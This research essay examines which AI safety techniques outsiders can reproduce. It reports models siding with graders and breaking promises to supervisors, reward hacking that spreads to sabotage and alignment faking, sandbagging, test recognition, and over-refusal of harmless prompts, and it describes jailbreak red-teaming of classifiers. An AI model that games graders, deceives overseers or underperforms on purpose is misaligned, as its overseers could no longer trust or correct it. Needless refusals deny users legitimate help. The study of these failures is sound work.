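The figures for o3 come from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Using the study's technique requires much less access than producing its most important result did. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, asked whether reinforcement learning makes models pursue high scores from the grader instead of what developers or users want. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these aims when the grader rewards what the developers intended, because both lead to the same behaviour.

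The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They wrote fictional articles, memos and transcripts describing a world in which, for example, the grader rewards one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy trained on about 20 million words or parts of words. If *R* is how often a copy uses the first style, the basic measure is

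*R*(grader rewards first style, leadership prefers second) − *R*(grader rewards second style, leadership prefers first)

A positive result means the model tends to follow the grader. The documents need to set the grader's preference against another authority's, because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that everyone else shares it. In early experiments without this contrast, the method failed to identify which authority a model had been trained to please.

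An outsider can use this design on any model they can fine-tune. Højmark and colleagues used it on gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. But they had to revise the documents and training settings many times to get reliable results. An outsider who applies the method to a new model and finds no effect won't know whether the model is indifferent to the grader or the documents were poor.

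The study's main finding required the highest level of model access. The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a single capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. They trained 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering different coding styles and pairs of authorities, and found that the tendency to side with the grader rose over the run. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

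They then tested honesty, using a task in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but needed it to finish the work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Only someone with access to OpenAI's checkpoints can repeat this comparison. It also comes from one run of one model family, so outsiders can't check whether that run was typical of OpenAI's training.

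Publishing the final weights of o3 wouldn't solve this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends open weights as a way to check developers' claims, but accepts that outsiders can't reproduce a training run without the data and code. They could run their own reinforcement learning on an open-weight model and save checkpoints, which would test whether the trend is general but wouldn't confirm what happened inside OpenAI.

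The access needed to show that a technique works therefore depends on the exact claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues list what a reader would need to check several common types of claim. For a claim that a model refuses 94 per cent of harmful prompts, they list the prompts, the scoring rules, the judging procedure and the model's version, but not the model's weights. For a claim that a training method makes a model refuse 99 per cent of attempts to get around its safeguards, they include the trained checkpoint. If a lab can't publish such material, they propose that it show the material to a confidential panel or make a weaker claim.

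### Whether results on open-weight models carry over

A technique may work on an open-weight model and fail on a frontier one, in which case outsiders could run it successfully and still learn little about the models that matter most. Recent comparisons suggest that results often carry over in direction but not in size.

Højmark and colleagues provide one such comparison. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gave them versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. In both cases, the cheating version followed the grader more than the original did. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 on Kimi K2.5. The rise over o3's training is in the same direction. An outsider who had tested only Kimi K2.5 would have found the direction of the effect but badly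 underestimated how large it can be.

Petri's second version produced similar results. Anthropic rewrote its seeds to be more realistic and added a filter that catches implausible moves by the auditor. Most of the ten target models then wrote less often that they might be in a test. The drop was especially large in recent Claude models, with a median of 47.3 per cent.

Open and closed models also differ in how well they behave. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on alignment and found an average of 4.05 for closed models and 3.41 for open ones, a gap of 16 per cent of the scale. The nine lowest scores all belonged to open models. But one open model, gpt-oss-120b, came seventh overall, which suggests that the gap depends more on how developers train their models than on whether they publish the weights.

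Closed models can also differ greatly from one another. In Anthropic's first Petri results, the open-weight Kimi K2 scored about the same for misaligned behaviour as the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o (roughly 0.42 to 0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored about 0.15. An outsider who needs a substitute for a particular frontier model should therefore choose one with similar training and behaviour, and shouldn't assume that another closed model would be better.

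Similar training may be hard to arrange, because small differences in training can change results even when the base model is the same. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Every model started from the same Llama model, and the groups differed only in the methods used to implant and conceal the behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of these methods best represents a future frontier model. They also warn that behaviours implanted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to detect than ones that develop during ordinary training.

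A more capable model may also recognise a test that a weaker one wouldn't. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preference in a prompt. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. For such a model, a measurement that once needed only text now needs fine-tuning, and the researchers warn that future models may detect the implanted beliefs as well. A technique can therefore move up the ladder as models improve, so outsiders who relied on a public API for one generation of models may need the lab's help with the next.

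## Dependence on private data, scale and infrastructure

Outsiders who can retrain an open-weight model may still be unable to use a lab's technique because they lack the examples the lab trained on, the money to run the method, or the systems the lab ran it on.

A substitution test measures how much each of these matters. The tester replaces one private input with the best alternative that outsiders can get, changes nothing else, and runs the technique again. Let *S*₀ be the score without the technique, *S*₁ the score with the lab's input and *S*₂ the score with the substitute. Dependence is the share of the improvement that the substitute loses:

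(*S*₁ − *S*₂) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

Suppose a model refuses 40 per cent of harmful requests before training, 90 per cent after training on the lab's data and 80 per cent after training on public data. Using public data instead loses 10 of the 50 percentage points gained with the lab's data, so the technique's dependence on the lab's data is 20 per cent.

Only the lab can measure *S*₁, because only the lab has the private input. But no method can score above 100 per cent, so outsiders can substitute 100 for *S*₁ to calculate the maximum possible dependence. If their own version scores close to 100, dependence must be small.

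### Private data

A technique depends on private data if it works worse without the lab's own training examples, written policies or collected conversations. Constitutional classifiers and deliberative alignment should depend fairly little on private data, because people write the rules and a model then writes most of the training examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

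| Step | Main input | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List forbidden and permitted topics | The "constitution" | Yes, for chemical weapons |
| 2. Write requests and answers on each topic | A model trained to help with anything | No |
| 3. Remove accidental refusals | Any capable model with a suitable prompt | Yes |
| 4. Translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples | Known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) | Mostly; Anthropic withheld some details for security |
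| 5. Invent new attacks | The same unrestricted model | No |
| 6. Add harmless conversations | Data collected from contractors | No |
| 7. Fine-tune the classifiers | Claude models | No |
| 8. Set the threshold for blocking | Public chat data and Anthropic's own set of jailbreaks | Partly |
| 9. Check refusals of ordinary requests | Conversations from Claude.ai | No |

The unrestricted model is probably the hardest of these to replace. It generated the examples and the attacks, and also supplied the reference answers Anthropic used to judge whether a jailbreak had worked. Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing, but if that model is weaker at chemistry, its examples will be less realistic.

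The harmless conversations look easier to replace. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44 per cent of Claude.ai traffic, too much for any company to tolerate. A later version, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic achieved this by greatly lengthening the list of permitted topics, resetting the thresholds and disguising its examples in more ways. Outsiders can do all three, and the published list of permitted topics ranges from the chemistry of fireworks to making a sandwich.

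Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tried to build one component of a newer version of the system from public sources. The component is a probe, a small statistical detector that reads the guarded model's internal activations. They found existing public datasets unsuitable. On some, a probe was almost perfect after 32 examples, often because single words revealed the answer. Others had too few examples for performance to level off.

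Wu and Wei therefore made six new datasets of up to a million examples each. For one of them, they took harmful requests from 31 public collections and had Claude rewrite each one and write a harmless counterpart. For instance, a request about which printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes is paired with one about stage money. An outsider could do the same with an ordinary API account. Their work shows that a substitute for Anthropic's private data is possible, but they didn't train the same probes on the private data, so they didn't measure how much performance is lost by using the substitute.

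OpenAI needed no human-written answers for deliberative alignment, only policies, prompts sorted by safety category, and models. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) objected in *STAR-1* that the method relied on proprietary data and an expensive two-stage training process. They replaced the private ingredients and left out the second stage, reinforcement learning.

| Ingredient | OpenAI | Wang and colleagues |
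|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Internal | 40,961 harmful requests from 18 public sources |
| Policies | Internal | Eight, based on the public usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic |
| Model that writes the reasoning | An o-series model without safety training | DeepSeek-R1, which is open-weight |
| Filter | A reward model that sees the policies | GPT-4o, through its API |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No |

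GPT-4o scored each example out of ten for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept only the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three, then cut these to 1,000 while preserving a spread of topics and sources. They fine-tuned five open-weight reasoning models on this smaller set and measured how often the models responded safely on four public benchmarks. The last column below gives an upper bound on dependence, calculated with the method described earlier.

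| Model size (parameters) | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Highest possible dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.8% | 90.3% | 15% |
| 7 billion | 45.4% | 93.3% | 12% |
| 8 billion | 55.7% | 94.6% | 12% |
| 14 billion | 64.5% | 95.6% | 12% |
| 32 billion | 68.4% | 96.1% | 12% |

All of OpenAI's private inputs together could therefore have added little for models of this kind on these benchmarks. The quality of the examples mattered much more than their number. An older public dataset of 40,000 examples, whose reasoning didn't cite specific policies, brought the 7-billion-parameter model to only 70.6 per cent. A thousand examples that GPT-4o scored lower brought it to 83.9 per cent. Outsiders can also do better than STAR-1, since *AdvChain* (2025) reports significantly fewer successful attacks after training on the same number of examples.

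The result looks worse on harmless requests. OpenAI reported that its o1 model became better at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the 7-billion STAR-1 model on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The model refused 36.4 per cent of them, up from 1.6 per cent before the training. It was also less reliable when it had to piece together a harmful request from fragments of a long document. The open version therefore reproduced OpenAI's improvement on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, and a model that refuses over a third of such harmless prompts would be hard to sell.

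This is a hard case because nobody can tell which missing ingredient is responsible. Private data may be one cause. OpenAI's prompts may have included many borderline requests, whereas all 1,000 prompts in STAR-1 were harmful. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, the share of harmless prompts that two of their models answered rose from 68.9 to 78.1 per cent, but the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent. Better public data therefore fixes part of the problem, with some loss of safety.

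But the missing reinforcement learning or the weaker starting models could also explain it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) restored the reinforcement learning stage, using an open-weight safety classifier to supply the reward. The resulting models still gave some unsafe answers, and their internal states were closer to those of the original model during these answers than during safe ones. This suggests that the original model's behavior had survived the training. If the problem lies in the starting model, no dataset, public or private, would have prevented it by itself. OpenAI could settle the question by training one of its own models on STAR-1's prompts and policies and keeping the rest of its process the same.

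### Scale

A technique depends on scale if it works only on large models or costs more than most outsiders can pay. Researchers test for the first problem by running the technique on models of several sizes, and for the second by adding up its costs. Cheaper computing lowers those costs directly, but it helps with the first problem only by letting outsiders run larger models.

Wu and Wei's probes show a size effect that grows gradually. They trained probes on 20 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. One task was to tell true statements from false ones. The error *E* is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement and a random false one in the wrong order, so guessing gives 0.5. For the Qwen2.5 models, with plenty of training examples, the error was roughly

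*E*(*N*) = 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22)

where *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14 per cent, and there is no size below which the method fails. With a limited number of labelled examples *D*, the error is higher:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*)

The second formula shows how far more data can make up for a smaller model. It predicts that a 7-billion-parameter model needs 100,000 examples to reach an error of about 0.10, while a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 3,600. Beyond that point, more examples barely help the smaller model, because its predicted error can't fall below 0.098, while the larger model's can fall to 0.059. These figures are approximate, since the formula's predictions typically differ from the measured error by about 0.03.

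A university could use such a formula to estimate how well a probe would work on a model too large for the university to run. When fitted to the smaller models in a family, the formulas predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases. They are less useful for a closed model, because the benefit of size varies between families. Doubling the size cut the error by 24 per cent for Qwen3.5 but by only 7 per cent for Ministral-3, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the figure for Claude. However, Sharma and colleagues report that their classifiers became more robust with size across five versions of one Claude model.

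Deliberative alignment is harder to classify. The model being trained can be small, as the 1.5-billion-parameter STAR-1 model shows, but it helps if that model already reasons before it answers. Ordinary chat models improved more when Wang and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the training examples and kept only the answers.

The size of the teacher, the model that writes the examples, does matter. When Pathmanathan and Huang used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters, their best student, with 14 billion, lost 48 to 57 per cent of its score on tests of general usefulness. Students of larger teachers lost less, but they weren't always safer. A small developer therefore needs a strong model once, to write the examples, and can do everything else with modest equipment. Even that step is optional, because DeepSeek-R1 is open-weight and its examples are public. Wang and colleagues trained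 an 8-billion-parameter model on them in 45 minutes on eight mid-range graphics cards, which would cost $3 at an assumed rental price of 50 cents per card per hour.

Constitutional classifiers have a running cost as well, because they check every conversation. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai. On average, the model read 19,323 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote 607. At the list prices of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model behind the classifiers, cost $0.80 and $4. One average exchange therefore cost:

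| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet answers the user | 19,323 | 607 | 6.71 cents |
| Haiku checks the request | 19,323 | 1 | 1.55 cents |
| Haiku checks the answer | 607 | 0 | 0.05 cents |

The two checks add 1.6 cents to the 6.7-cent cost of each answer, or about 24 per cent, in line with the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues report. Almost all of the added cost comes from reading the request a second time. A service that handles a million such exchanges a month would spend $67,000 on answers and $16,000 on the checks.

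Anthropic has since redesigned the filter to use much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts a probe in front of the classifier. The probe reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed to produce its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It passes only the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The new design needs 3.5 per cent of the computation of the old one. If the bill fell in proportion, it would drop from $16,000 a month to about $560.

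The new system also seems to work better. Attackers found 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the old system, though the new figure is based on one successful attack in about 198,000 attempts.

Falling prices can make a technique more separable over time. If all models become cheaper at the same rate, the filter still adds 24 per cent to the cost of an answer, but a university with a fixed budget can afford to run both the model and the filter more often. A commercial service cares more about the percentage, which only a better design or a relatively cheaper classifier reduces. The saving that Cunningham and colleagues achieved came from the probe as well as from newer models and more efficient software.

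The probe also makes the technique less separable, because it needs the guarded model's activations. So a company that builds on another lab's API can use the 2025 filter but not the 2026 one.

Running costs scale with the number of users, so a small company pays less. Fixed costs are more likely to exclude it. For example, Anthropic paid $95,000 in rewards to people who tried to break its first classifiers, and it estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. A small developer can copy the classifiers cheaply, but it would have to pay to test its own version because Anthropic's testing covered only Anthropic's classifiers.

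### Infrastructure

A technique depends on infrastructure if it needs the lab's training environments, the software that serves its models to users, or its usage logs. An outsider can test this by running the same method on public equivalents and comparing the results.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of whether developers need private usage logs to tune a classifier. The team tuned two versions of its classifiers to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI models. On Anthropic's real traffic, one version refused 0.073 per cent and the other 0.038 per cent. WildChat was therefore good enough to keep refusals rare, but it is a poor guide to which of two good filters would annoy customers less, because one version refused about twice as much real traffic as the other despite their equal refusal rates on WildChat.

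The serving software matters because a filter has to interrupt an answer while the model is still writing it. In the programme that rewarded invited outsiders for breaking Anthropic's first classifiers, a mistake in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. This made it look as though one participant had beaten the classifiers completely. Outsiders who run an open-weight model control their own serving software and can build such a filter into it, but they also have to find mistakes like this themselves.

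Training environments are the hardest part to replace, especially for producing evidence. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) tests OpenAI's successor to deliberative alignment, which rewards a model for the most helpful answer that stays within policy. To check whether the new method caused the improvement, it compares two models trained with the same architecture, data and other steps but different safety methods. The comparison uses about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. An outsider can run the same comparison on a small open-weight model with public prompts, but can't train two near-copies of a commercial model to see whether the result holds there.

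Anyone who can train a model can use inoculation prompting, because it only requires adding a line of text, but the more persuasive evidence for it came from inside Anthropic. Wichers and colleagues tested it only by fine-tuning on demonstrations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) used coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs that were known to allow cheating. The model learned to cheat, then attempted sabotage and pretended to be aligned in other settings. A single line in the training prompt that described cheating as acceptable cut this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated almost all the time.

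The training environment matters because researchers who fine-tune a model on demonstrations decide how many examples of cheating it sees, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples. A prompt that permits cheating may therefore also cause more of it during reinforcement learning. A lab needs to know whether the protection still works when that happens, and it can't learn this from fine-tuning on demonstrations.

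Outsiders can test inoculation prompting without Anthropic's environments by building programming tasks with tests that a model can tamper with, then running reinforcement learning on an open-weight model. They can't reproduce the realism of Anthropic's environments, though even Anthropic's experiment was partly artificial, since the researchers had first told the model about ways to cheat. Using inoculation prompting therefore depends very little on infrastructure, while gathering evidence about it depends moderately on infrastructure.

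Kutasov and colleagues (2026) raise a similar problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, though their result involves much more than one line of text. At Anthropic, they trained older Claude models on several kinds of material. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

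An outsider can't repeat this experiment exactly without Anthropic's documents and the same Claude models. But other developers don't need to reproduce the exact figures to learn whether training on advice and reasons carries over to new situations better than training on cases like the test. They could write three sets of material of equal length: one of advice, one of documents and stories, and one of cases like the test. They could then train a copy of the same open-weight model on each set and audit all three with a tool such as Petri.

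If the advice did better again, the finding would no longer depend on anything Anthropic owns. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the outsider's documents might be worse than Anthropic's, or the method might need a model that already has a well-developed character. Anthropic could rule out the first explanation by releasing its training documents, which would give up much less than releasing a model.

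### What a paper leaves out

Even with equivalent data, models and equipment, a team that follows a paper closely may fail because it lacks tacit knowledge. This is know-how that people use without writing it down, often because they don't realise it matters. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins looked at laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None had managed it from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

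In AI, the step missing from a published method might be an old script that deletes very short answers from every dataset. A team that has always used the script has never seen what happens without it and has no reason to mention it. An outsider then trains on data that still includes the short answers, gets a worse model and concludes that the method doesn't work.

Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on tacit knowledge with an appendix of "missable tips". They warn that even a model trained to help with anything sometimes refuses, and that these refusals spoil the training data unless someone removes them. Adding low-quality examples of attacks can make a classifier worse. They also found that training was more stable when they gradually changed how they scored the output classifier during the run. They say they haven't confirmed every tip in a controlled experiment. Such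 a list makes some tacit knowledge part of the published method, but it can include only what the team noticed.

Researchers also leave things out knowingly. Anthropic withheld some details of the classifiers for security, and Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that developers usually keep back the jailbreaks they tested against. Sometimes the reason is a lack of time. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how the company and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to teach two models not to covertly withhold or distort information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of such behaviour in o3 fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent across 26 tests.

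A draft of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reported what happened when the researchers gave the treated o4-mini further training in general capabilities. In one test, cases of deliberate underperformance rose from 0 to 14 out of 600. The researchers cut that section because they hadn't had time to check it properly, and one of them later published it separately. The result may be among the most useful things to know for a developer that plans to apply the method before the end of training.

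Two replication teams could measure how much tacit knowledge a technique requires. One would work only from the paper, the other could also question its writers, and the difference between their results would show what the paper leaves out. Wu and Wei's work on probes can't serve as the paper-only attempt, because Wei helped lead Anthropic's work on the classifiers. Wang and colleagues come closer, since none of them worked at OpenAI. Their models refused too many harmless requests, perhaps because they skipped reinforcement learning or because OpenAI's team left out a step that seemed too routine to write down.

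## Spillover from safety techniques into product quality

Some safety techniques have product-quality spillover, meaning they make a model more useful even to customers who don't care about safety. The open version of deliberative alignment instead made a model safer but more annoying to use, because the model refused over a third of harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

Spillover is separate from dependence. To measure spillover, a tester applies the technique with all the lab's private inputs and checks whether the model improves at ordinary tasks. For example, a deception detector fitted to one lab's model has high dependence but no spillover.

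The alignment tax is the loss of usefulness, or the added cost, that a technique imposes. A technique can impose this tax and also have spillover benefits, because usefulness has many parts. For example, a model may get better at following instructions and worse at translating French. A tax discourages other developers from adopting a technique that a lab publishes, while spillover encourages them to adopt it but may also give the lab a commercial reason to keep it private.

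### Safety relative to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call spillover from safety research into general capabilities a "capabilities externality". They use "general capabilities" to mean accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks. They worry about safety research that raises these capabilities. A more capable model avoids some accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They therefore count a technique as safety progress if it improves safety relative to general capabilities.

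One example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. In a comparison of image classifiers, those that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, were generally better at detecting anomalies too. A researcher could therefore report progress on anomaly detection just by training a more accurate classifier, even if it was no safer than classifiers that accurate normally are. But detection could also be improved with little change in accuracy, and a method that does this meets the criterion.

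The criterion can be written as a formula. Let Δ*S* be the change in the safety score, Δ*C* the change in capability, and β the number of points of safety that usually come with one extra point of capability. Then

safety progress = Δ*S* − β × Δ*C*

Suppose each one-point gain in accuracy usually comes with a half-point gain in anomaly detection, and a new method raises accuracy by 4 points and detection by 10. The accuracy gain accounts for 2 of the 10 detection points, and the other 8 are safety progress.

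A lab deciding what to share also needs to look at Δ*C* by itself. The method in this example easily meets the criterion, but it would still make a competitor's classifier 4 points more accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika were mainly advising researchers on which projects to pursue, where a large gain in safety may justify a small gain in capability. The stricter standard they describe for cautious researchers, almost no effect on capability, is closer to what separability requires.

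### Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika later helped test whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their paper after the practice of presenting a capability improvement as a safety advance. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and put the results in a table *B* with one row per model. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or *PC*₁. The capability score of model *i* is

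capability score of *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the chat models. For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues then calculated

capability correlation = corr(capability score, safety score)

across all the models. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' rankings and ignores the distances between them.

For example, if there are only two capability benchmarks and they rise together, *PC*₁ weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2.

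| Model | Mathematics | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −1.87 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 60 | −0.58 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 50 | −0.50 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 0.79 | 55 | 70 |
| E | 90 | 80 | 2.15 | 70 | 55 |

For five models, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 120. The truthfulness and capability rankings differ only in the order of B and C, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For jailbreaks the sum is 26, which gives −0.3. In this example, a developer could raise its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but that wouldn't help with jailbreaks.

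The real benchmarks varied just as widely. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
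| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people have written | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

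For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 per cent as low. About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. Some of these results are unsurprising. QuALITY is a reading test that researchers borrow for experiments on supervising models more capable than the supervisor, so better readers should score higher. The MT-Bench result matters more here, because it suggests that training a model towards what people prefer also rewards general competence.

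These correlations may also have changed since 2024. Ren and colleagues' companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, notes that truthfulness was less closely tied to scale in weaker models, and predicts that sycophancy may also become more closely tied to scale as models improve. The most capable models listed in the paper include Llama 3 70B, which is far behind current models.

### What a correlation can't show about one technique

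Ren and colleagues calculated their benchmark correlations across models that differ in size, data and training, so the correlations can't show what happens when a developer applies one technique to one model. Scores on a benchmark can correlate closely with capability across models even though some techniques raise a model's score without making it more capable.

The Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the truth, is a good example. Across chat models, it had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. In simplified form, for a model that is equally confident in all its answers, it is

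Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower score is better. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time but always reports 90 per cent confidence. Its score is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. If a developer adjusts the reported confidence to 70 per cent, the first term disappears and the score improves to 0.21. The model still gives the same answers, so the adjustment improves its calibration but not its accuracy.

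Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model, but is misleading when they compare different models. They would still prefer a measure that separates calibration from accuracy automatically, because researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. The first term of the formula is such a measure, and its square root had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent with accuracy.

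A technique can have spillover even if it targets a benchmark that correlates weakly with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, has little to do with capability across models, but a particular method of training for it could make a model refuse ordinary requests or follow instructions more closely.

A controlled comparison would avoid both mistakes. A lab would train two copies of the same model, one with the safety technique and one with an equal amount of ordinary post-training. It would then test both copies for safety and on ordinary tasks, preferably with raters who don't know which copy they are judging. If *U* is the usefulness score,

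spillover = *U*(with the technique) − *U*(with ordinary training)

The lab needs the second copy, which gets ordinary training without the technique, because almost any further training may improve a model. If a model's usefulness score rises from 60 to 66 with the technique but would have risen to 65 with ordinary training, the spillover is only 1 point, although the first copy alone would suggest 6. The lab should also repeat the comparison several times, since two training runs can differ by chance.

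### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers first used RLHF to train Atari-playing programs and simulated robots, and later to train language models to summarise text. Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, saw it as a basic solution needed before tackling harder alignment problems.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to OpenAI's GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers to provide training data for the reward model. Many of the prompts came from people using OpenAI's API. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

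Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was a better product because it was better at doing what people asked, even though it didn't know more than GPT-3.

The comparison with GPT-3 combines the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a version trained only by imitation, and raters preferred InstructGPT 73.4 per cent of the time. This is closer to a controlled comparison and still shows a large spillover from reinforcement learning. Its main weakness is that the same group of people supplied the training rankings and judged the results, although contractors who hadn't supplied any training data preferred InstructGPT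 at about the same rate.

The effects on safety were mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias.

RLHF also imposed an "alignment tax", in that InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing some of the original pretraining into the reinforcement learning, without making contractors like the answers any less. A lab that looked only at the public tests would have concluded that RLHF made the model worse, even though customers would have strongly preferred the new version.

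OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people in AI safety then argued that RLHF had done more harm than good because it had made AI more profitable and attracted investment.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended this research while accepting that it had costs. He argued that researchers learn more about how a method fails by building it than by speculating, and that more ambitious alignment proposals use the same components. He accepted that RLHF made models more useful, but thought the commercial effect was small at that point because imitation learning worked "nearly as well". He added that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more likely that someone else would have developed it. He took seriously the objection that RLHF could hide problems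 by training models to avoid behaviour that looks bad, but thought developers would find other ways to hide the same problems.

A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought that the chat interface, easy access and two years of unnoticed progress in the underlying models mattered much more than RLHF, and that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

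The main disagreement was therefore about how well a version of ChatGPT without RLHF would have done. Commenters looked for evidence in two models OpenAI had sold to developers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought the difference in quality was real but modest. But the two models may also have had different training data, so the comparison wasn't controlled. The InstructGPT result suggests that "nearly as well" understated the difference, since users would notice if one model won almost three out of four comparisons. But it doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's users would have stayed away from a slightly worse chatbot.

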